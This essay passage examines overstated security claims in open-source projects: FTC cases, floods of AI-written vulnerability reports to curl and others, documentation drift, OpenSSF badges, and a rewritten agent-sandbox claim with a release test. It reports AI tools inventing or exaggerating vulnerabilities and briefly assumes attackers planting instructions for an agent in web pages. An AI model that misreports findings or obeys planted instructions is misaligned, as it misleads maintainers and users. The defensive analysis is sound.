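An unpaid volunteer who maintains a scanner will have no legal duty to correct its README. Pressure may come instead from manufacturers that build the scanner into their products, because they must exercise due diligence over it and so have a reason to ask what it misses. Volunteers may then get more questions from these companies while remaining unpaid.

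### Deceptive security claims in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead US consumers about security. It alleged that the web host GoDaddy had advertised "award-winning security" without using standard protections, such as a second login step. The commission's final order forbids GoDaddy from misrepresenting its security and requires it to hire an independent assessor.

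Another case shows how a claim can outlast the evidence for it. Illusory Systems, which traded as Nomad, ran a service for moving cryptocurrency and advertised it as "security-first", according to the FTC. CyberScoop's *FTC settles with Illusory Systems in 2022 cryptocurrency hack* reports the agency's allegation that the company added poorly tested code in June 2022, after a security audit. A month later, thieves used a flaw in that code to steal $186 million. Because the auditors had never seen the code, their audit could not have supported a claim about its security. More than three years after the theft, the settlement was still provisional, and the FTC (2025) invited comments on it until 20 January 2026.

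The FTC has ordered Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text, to have reliable evidence for claims about the detector when it makes them. The order concerns accuracy rather than security, but its rule would suit safety claims well. If software companies followed the same rule, they would have to test a safeguard before calling it safe and could not leave that work to outsiders.

The agency usually acts late and against companies with customers. National Law Review's *When “We Take Security Seriously” Isn’t Enough* (2026) describes another final order, from June 2026, over the gap between what an education company promised about student data and what it did. None of these orders concerned a volunteer's README, but they give a company's lawyers a reason to read a launch post before it is published.

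### More reports and the same few maintainers

AI has made it much easier to look for flaws, but people still have to judge the results. curl's trouble began with reports of invented vulnerabilities. The project had run a bounty programme since April 2019 and, by AISLE's count, had paid more than $90,000 for 81 discoveries. On 26 January 2026, Stenberg (2026) announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that payments would stop at the end of the month. The project's notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, says that bounties give people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems.

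The maintainers moved reporting to GitHub at the same time. They soon called this a mistake and returned to the bounty platform HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards (Stenberg, 2026, *curl security moves again*).

By late May, after ending its bounty, curl was getting more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. The reports were also much better, and by autumn Stenberg wrote that invented ones had been "practically gone" since spring. Removing the money may have driven away some dishonest reporters, but better AI models probably did more to improve the reports, since nearly everyone who still sent them was using AI. Many of these people evidently wanted something other than money.

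Most AI reports now describe something real but exaggerate its importance. Three reviews of curl in 2026 had similar results:

| Review | What the reviewers reported | Vulnerabilities that curl confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos model, May | 5 "confirmed" vulnerabilities | 1 |
| Trail of Bits engineer, probably with OpenAI models, June | 22 issues of varying severity | 1 |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November | 45 vulnerabilities | 5 |

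The June figures come from Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. Of the 45 findings in November, the maintainers judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs. The last one reversed the facts, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The maintainers had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, which partly explains the low confirmation rate.

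### Fabricated conditions

AI security reports can also go wrong by assuming the attacker has powers that the software was never meant to resist. In *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports* (2026), the developer defnull described several examples. One report warned that an attacker could run code through a website's signed cookies, which the server opened with pickle, but only if the attacker had already stolen the signing key. Another showed that an internal function could fail when called directly, but not how anyone outside the program could reach it.

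defnull recommends asking for a demonstration of the whole attack under realistic conditions, or for an explanation of how those conditions could arise. If the report assumes an earlier break-in, the maintainer should judge how much extra harm the reported flaw adds. If it assumes careless set-up, the maintainer should check whether the documentation is clear and the defaults are secure.

This is sound advice, but a maintainer could use the same reasoning to dismiss a valid criticism. Anyscale used similar reasoning to defend Ray in 2023, but Ray's default settings failed defnull's test, and attackers later took over hundreds of exposed clusters. A written threat model helps a maintainer reject fabricated conditions only if it describes how people actually use the tool.

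### Real vulnerabilities found with AI

Maintainers who ignored AI reports would miss serious flaws. Stenberg concluded in May 2026 that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing". But in September a researcher at Anthropic used the company's scanner to find one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in years. The flaw could, in rare circumstances, let a malicious server run code on the machine of someone uploading a file to it. curl's maintainers confirmed it within hours and brought their next release forward by two weeks. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl in less than a year.

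The maintainer of the file-copying program rclone, whom Willison quotes, had a similar experience. The project received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years and then more than 40 in a single month, roughly 240 times the earlier monthly rate. About three quarters of the reports contained something worth looking at, so the maintainer could not safely discard them. GitHub also took three to four weeks to assign each CVE number, up from two or three days, and the maintainer had to publish fixes before the numbers arrived.

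In the PHP case, the security firm Wiz used AI to find one of the two flaws on 19 August 2026 and had confirmed attacks on two popular website systems by 21 August. It reported the flaw on 24 August. PHP's security team took four weeks to acknowledge the report and 58 days to release a patch, on 21 October.

curl responded to the flood by sharing the work. Since 26 October its maintainers have asked people to report minor and moderate vulnerabilities as public issues, and they keep only the serious ones private. Anyone can now argue with a severity rating or suggest a better fix. Attackers get to see the minor flaws earlier too, a cost that Stenberg accepts because he sees no other way to cope.

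### AI reports as corrections to documentation

AI tools could also help with the complaints that bounties neglect. Stenberg lists finding code comments that don't match what the code does as one of their strengths. Comparing a README with its program in the same way would reveal many overclaims, and repeating the check for each release would take little effort.

Some AI reports labelled as vulnerabilities already amount to complaints about wording. Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026* notes that the underlying problem in several recent reports was unclear documentation. But three of Mythos's five findings described limits that curl's documentation already stated. A reporter could prevent both kinds of confusion by quoting the sentence that the software contradicts and proposing a more accurate one. Maintainers already ask for a suggested patch with each report, and they could ask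 for this too.

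## What keeps a corrected claim in place

After a maintainer accepts a more accurate sentence, a later release may bring back the old wording, another page of the same project may contradict the new one, and people elsewhere may go on repeating the claim it replaced. A durable correction therefore has to pass three tests:

- **Survival:** later releases keep the narrower wording.
- **Consistency:** the narrower wording appears wherever the project makes the claim, including the README, the reference pages and the launch post.
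- **Reach:** downstream guides, packages and databases repeat the narrower claim and not the old one.

### How the cases score

"Partly" under reach means that some downstream projects took up the narrower claim and others did not.

| Case | Survival | Consistency | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| AngularJS | Yes: the sandbox stayed out after version 1.6 | Partly: the announcement and the guide disagreed about the effect of removal | No: angular-expressions kept the sandbox |
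| vm2 | Partly: the advice against production use went when the project resumed | No: the feature list still promises security | Unknown |
| Cryptocat | Unknown after 2013 | Yes: warnings on the sign-in screen and the website | Unknown |
| PyTorch's loader | Yes, up to version 2.13 | Yes: policy, manual page and serialization note | Partly: ONNX Runtime writes "safer", Bandit still writes "safe" |
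| smolagents | Unknown: the last correction is too recent | Yes, since version 1.26.0 | No: a 2026 database record uses the old description |
| Microsoft's toolkit | Unknown | No: the launch claim is unchanged | No: other guides repeat the launch claim |
| Ray | Yes, from 2023 to 2026 | No: a 2025 announcement overstated the new authentication | Partly: Google Cloud and Red Hat acted on the limits, many operators did not |
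| TAR | Yes: the conference paper kept "hundreds of steps" | Unknown for the repository and model cards | No: a university page still has "thousands" |
| safetensors, picklescan, Model Context Protocol | No narrowing to score | No narrowing to score | No narrowing to score |

PyTorch's correction did best, but none fully passed the reach test, which is the hardest because maintainers can't edit other people's pages. For example, about six weeks after Hugging Face warned in the smolagents README against using the interpreter as a security boundary, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-542* (2026) repeated huntr's 2025 description of it as "the core security boundary". The record concerns an old version, but a developer who follows an alert to it will read the opposite of what the maintainers now advise.

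### How documentation goes out of date

A sentence can become false without anyone editing it when the code it describes changes. *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation* (Tan, Wagner and Treude, 2022) measured one form of this on GitHub. The study's program collected the names of functions, variables and other parts of the code from README files and wiki pages. It counted a reference as outdated if the name was in the code when the page was last edited but had since disappeared.

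Of 918 popular projects, 28.9% had at least one outdated reference when the researchers checked, and those references had been out of date for an average of 4.7 years. Of 800 projects, 82.3% had been out of date at some point in their history.

Of the 23,588 references that were ever outdated, 2,431, or about 10%, became outdated again after a fix. That figure may be too high, because the method counts a mass deletion and restoration of code as a fix. The researchers also notified 15 active Google projects of 19 outdated references. Maintainers fixed five of the references. Four projects said the reports were mistaken, and seven had not replied.

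This method would have missed most of the overclaims in the table. PyTorch's "weights_only" option stayed in the code while its description was too strong, so no name disappeared. *DocPrism* (2025) instead looks for contradictions in meaning between documentation and code in Python, TypeScript, C++ and Java. It estimates that at least 11% of non-trivial documented methods contradict their documentation. In 30% of the contradictions that reviewers confirmed, the documentation described a feature the code lacked, much like the verified identities in Microsoft's toolkit.

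AI coding agents may add to the backlog. De Michele and Tantithamthavorn (2026), in *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, examined 29,669 pull requests that five agents wrote for 2,585 projects between December 2024 and August 2025. All of them changed code, and 63.2% changed no documentation file. Among accepted bug fixes, 76.8% changed none, even though a bug fix is when a maintainer has the most reason to reread the claim.

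The gap also tended to last. When an agent changed a code file without updating the documentation, a later change to that file included documentation within 90 days 24% of the time, compared with 48% when the agent had updated documentation the first time. Part of the difference arises because documentation is a higher priority in some projects than in others, but a smaller gap remained between files in the same project.

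These numbers don't show that agents neglect documentation more than people do, since the researchers had no comparable data on human developers. Many internal fixes need no new documentation, and the study did not count explanations inside code files. None of the three studies looked at safety claims in particular, but they suggest that maintainers shouldn't expect to notice when a claim becomes outdated, because a false claim doesn't make the software fail.

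### Mechanisms in the code

A project that removes a safeguard can no longer overstate the protection it provides. But removal breaks programs that use the safeguard, and the project has to remain useful without it, as AngularJS did. Removal can fail if someone has already copied the safeguard, or if the maintainers later bring it back, as vm2's did.

Renaming a function is a gentler way to keep a corrected claim in place. A project could rename a function from "safe_load" to "restricted_load" without changing its behaviour. Since other programs call functions by name, the narrower claim would appear in every program that adopts the new version. No other mechanism described here carries a correction to downstream programs so directly. But every program that calls the function has to be updated, so maintainers usually keep the old name working for a while, and people who copy old tutorials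 go on using it. Microsoft handled this well when it gave its toolkit's old identity check a name beginning with "LegacyTrustedHeader".

A new default protects people who never read the claim, but it causes problems for those who relied on the old behaviour, as it did when PyTorch made its restricted loader the default.

One line in a start-up script can turn off PyTorch's default restriction for a whole application. The line sets an environment variable, which applies to every call that doesn't specify whether to use the restriction. Because the variable is set outside the program, a developer reading the code wouldn't see the change. A second variable forces the restriction on everywhere, even where the program turns it off. A company that loads many models could set this second variable instead of relying on each developer's choice.

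An automated test shows when a guarantee is broken. The test attempts the forbidden action, and the project's tools reject a change if the attempt succeeds. Somebody has to write the test and keep it running on every supported platform, and it catches only the attacks its developers thought of.

How maintainers define a successful fix also matters. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Vm2 package* lists an escape from vm2 3.11.5 on Node 26 that got around an earlier fix for the same guarantee. The maintainers had removed the functions that the earlier attack used, but the new attack took another route. A test that checked only whether those functions were gone would have passed. A better test would also have passed if the maintainers had run it only on older versions of Node.

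### Mechanisms in the project's procedures

If a project stores its threat model with the code and updates it for each release, outsiders can compare versions and see what changed. OpenSSF's *Open Source Project Security Baseline* (2026), a three-level checklist, requires threat modelling at its highest level, which is for projects with many regular users. It doesn't require them to publish the analysis, and it recommends updating it for new features or breaking changes. An outsider's successful attack is neither, so a project could follow this advice and still keep an assumption that the attack had disproved. Reviewing the threat model with every advisory would be better.

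The main requirement is time from people who can think like attackers. According to the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Notes Quarter of Growth with New Members*, dozens of projects met the Baseline and published their first formal threat models through the Security Slam 2026 event. That is encouraging, though producing a second version after the event is harder.

An owner is a named person responsible for keeping the security policy accurate. Without one, each maintainer can assume that somebody else will update it. Mikayla Gawarecki was something close to an owner for PyTorch's loader. She announced the new default, asked users to direct problems to the same account, and later wrote the list of limitations, but the correction still took six months. An owner can also leave, run out of time, or lack authority over a launch post on the company's site. A second owner would help with the first two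 problems but not the third.

Review means that someone other than the author approves each change to a claim. At its highest level, the Baseline requires at least one other human to approve any change before it enters the main version. OpenSSF defines "change" to include documentation, so this rule covers README edits. But none of the Baseline's requirements concerns the wording of safety claims, so the reviewer may check only the spelling. A useful reviewer would ask what evidence supports the new sentence and whether another page contradicts it.

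Review takes time, and a project with one maintainer can't do it at all. It can also become a formality. De Michele and Tantithamthavorn found that more than half of the accepted AI-written changes in their data were merged within five minutes, mostly through automation, which is too fast for anyone to weigh a safety claim.

A lone maintainer probably benefits most from an automated test, which needs no second person and keeps working when the maintainer is busy. A larger project should add review, because a test can pass even when the launch post contains a different claim. Neither method updates copies of the claim on other sites, so maintainers have to search for the old phrase and propose the edits themselves. For Bandit, changing "safe alternatives" to "safer alternatives" on one page would be a good start.

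### What an OpenSSF badge covers

OpenSSF also runs a programme that awards badges to projects that follow good practice. The middle level, set out in *FLOSS Best Practices Criteria (Silver Badge)*, includes three requirements that bear on safety claims. A project must document what users can and cannot expect from it in terms of security. It must fix known mistakes that make its documentation inconsistent with the current version. It must publish an assurance case, a written argument that the software meets its security requirements.

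In the assurance case, the project has to give reasons for believing what it promises, rather than only listing limits. It has to describe the threat model, identify the trust boundaries (where trusted and untrusted parts of a system meet), and argue that the developers applied secure design principles and countered common weaknesses.

The rule about known mistakes gives outsiders some leverage. If a project with a silver badge says in its README that a sandbox is secure and on another page that it isn't, a critic can report the contradiction as a defect the project has agreed to fix.

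Nobody routinely checks whether the argument is sound. Projects certify themselves, and OpenSSF's *Criteria Discussion* explains that paying outsiders to evaluate millions of projects would not scale. It calls the risk of false answers small because users can check them. *Getting an OpenSSF Baseline Badge with the Best Practices Badge System* (Wheeler, 2026) describes badge claims as "mostly self-assertions", although the answers are public and software can override some false ones. Software can confirm that a project's hosting site requires a second login step, but it is much less able to judge whether the word "secure" is justified.

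The rules also have gaps. A project may answer "not applicable" to the requirement on security expectations without giving a reason, and the answer counts as a pass. It can't do this for the assurance case, so it would still have to defend requirements it had never explained to users. OpenSSF's *FLOSS Best Practices Criteria (Gold Badge)* also requires a security review within the past five years. By that measure, the March 2023 audit of safetensors will remain recent enough until March 2028, however much the code changes.

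A silver badge is therefore reasonable evidence that a project has written down its promises and an argument for them, but weak evidence that the promises are true. It also doesn't cover claims that other people repeat. At any one time, only about 10% of projects pursuing a badge have reached even the lowest level.

### A rewritten claim and its test

Suppose a project advertises that "our sandbox safely runs any agent code". The maintainers could replace this invented claim with the following:

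> On Linux, with default settings, version 4.2 of the sandbox stops Python code written by an agent from reading or changing files outside its work folder and from opening network connections. This holds even if an attacker controls everything the agent reads, but not if the attacker has another way into the machine or exploits a flaw in Linux. The sandbox does not protect files inside the work folder or limit processor use. We run the attached test before every release. We last reviewed this claim on 1 December 2026, and the next review is due by 1 June 2027.

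The corrected claim replaces "safely" with two outcomes that an outsider can try to produce, and "any agent code" with Python code on one operating system. It assumes an attacker who can plant instructions in a web page but can't log in to the machine. People with an older copy can see from the version number that the claim may not apply to them, and the review date shows when somebody last took responsibility for it.

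The attached test has four steps:

1. Put a file containing a random word outside the work folder, and start a small server for the code to contact.
2. Using the same function that users call, with default settings, run programs that try to read the file, change it and reach the server.
3. Stop the release if the word appears in the output, the file has changed or the server has recorded a connection.
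4. Run the same programs without the sandbox, and stop the release unless every attempt succeeds.

The last step guards against a test that passes for the wrong reason, such as a mistyped file path, which would stop the programs from reading the file with or without the sandbox. Having the test call the same function that users call avoids the problem found in Microsoft's toolkit, where only the tests called the identity functions. The release tools should also check the claim's version and review date against the current ones, and stop if either is out of date.

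Suppose a researcher shows that code can open a connection through a permitted package. The maintainers can block the package and add the attack to step 2, or they can delete the promise about network connections and the part of the test that covers it. Either way, they change the claim and the test together. If a contributor later tries to restore "any agent code", a reviewer can ask which test supports the word "any", and no finite set of test programs could support it.

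The test ensures that fixes for known attacks keep working and shows outsiders exactly what would count as a failure, but it can't prove the claim.

### Whether anyone reads the limits

One objection is that many users will read only the first line of the replacement, which has about a hundred words, while the original claim had seven. The cases give this some support, because operators exposed Ray clusters despite the warnings in Ray's documentation, and reporters left Cryptocat's caveats until late in their articles. Neither case shows what share of users read the limits, so it is hard to say how much a shorter list would help.

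Where a warning appears probably matters as much as its length. In the vm2 README's entry for the setting that lets sandboxed code use all of Node's built-in modules, the maintainers warn that this "can be dangerous as new built-ins can be added". Much further down, in the advice on hardening, they explain that the setting already gives access to modules that run system commands, and they tell readers to treat it as a "non-sandbox configuration". A developer who looks up the setting is likely to see only the milder warning. Moving the stronger warning to the setting's entry would help more than writing another.

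The README for the hypothetical sandbox could open with "On Linux, keeps agent code out of files beyond its work folder and off the network by default," followed by a link to the full statement. The short version is no broader than the full one, and anyone who copies the whole sentence also copies its main conditions.

The software can enforce some of the other limits itself or warn users about them. It could refuse to start on an unsupported operating system, so that nobody has to remember that condition, and show a warning when a user turns on network access. The full list would still help companies that build the sandbox into their own products and researchers deciding whether they have found a break. Maintainers should also delete a limit from the list once a code fix makes it unnecessary. Otherwise the list will grow with every release, and users will have even less reason to read it.
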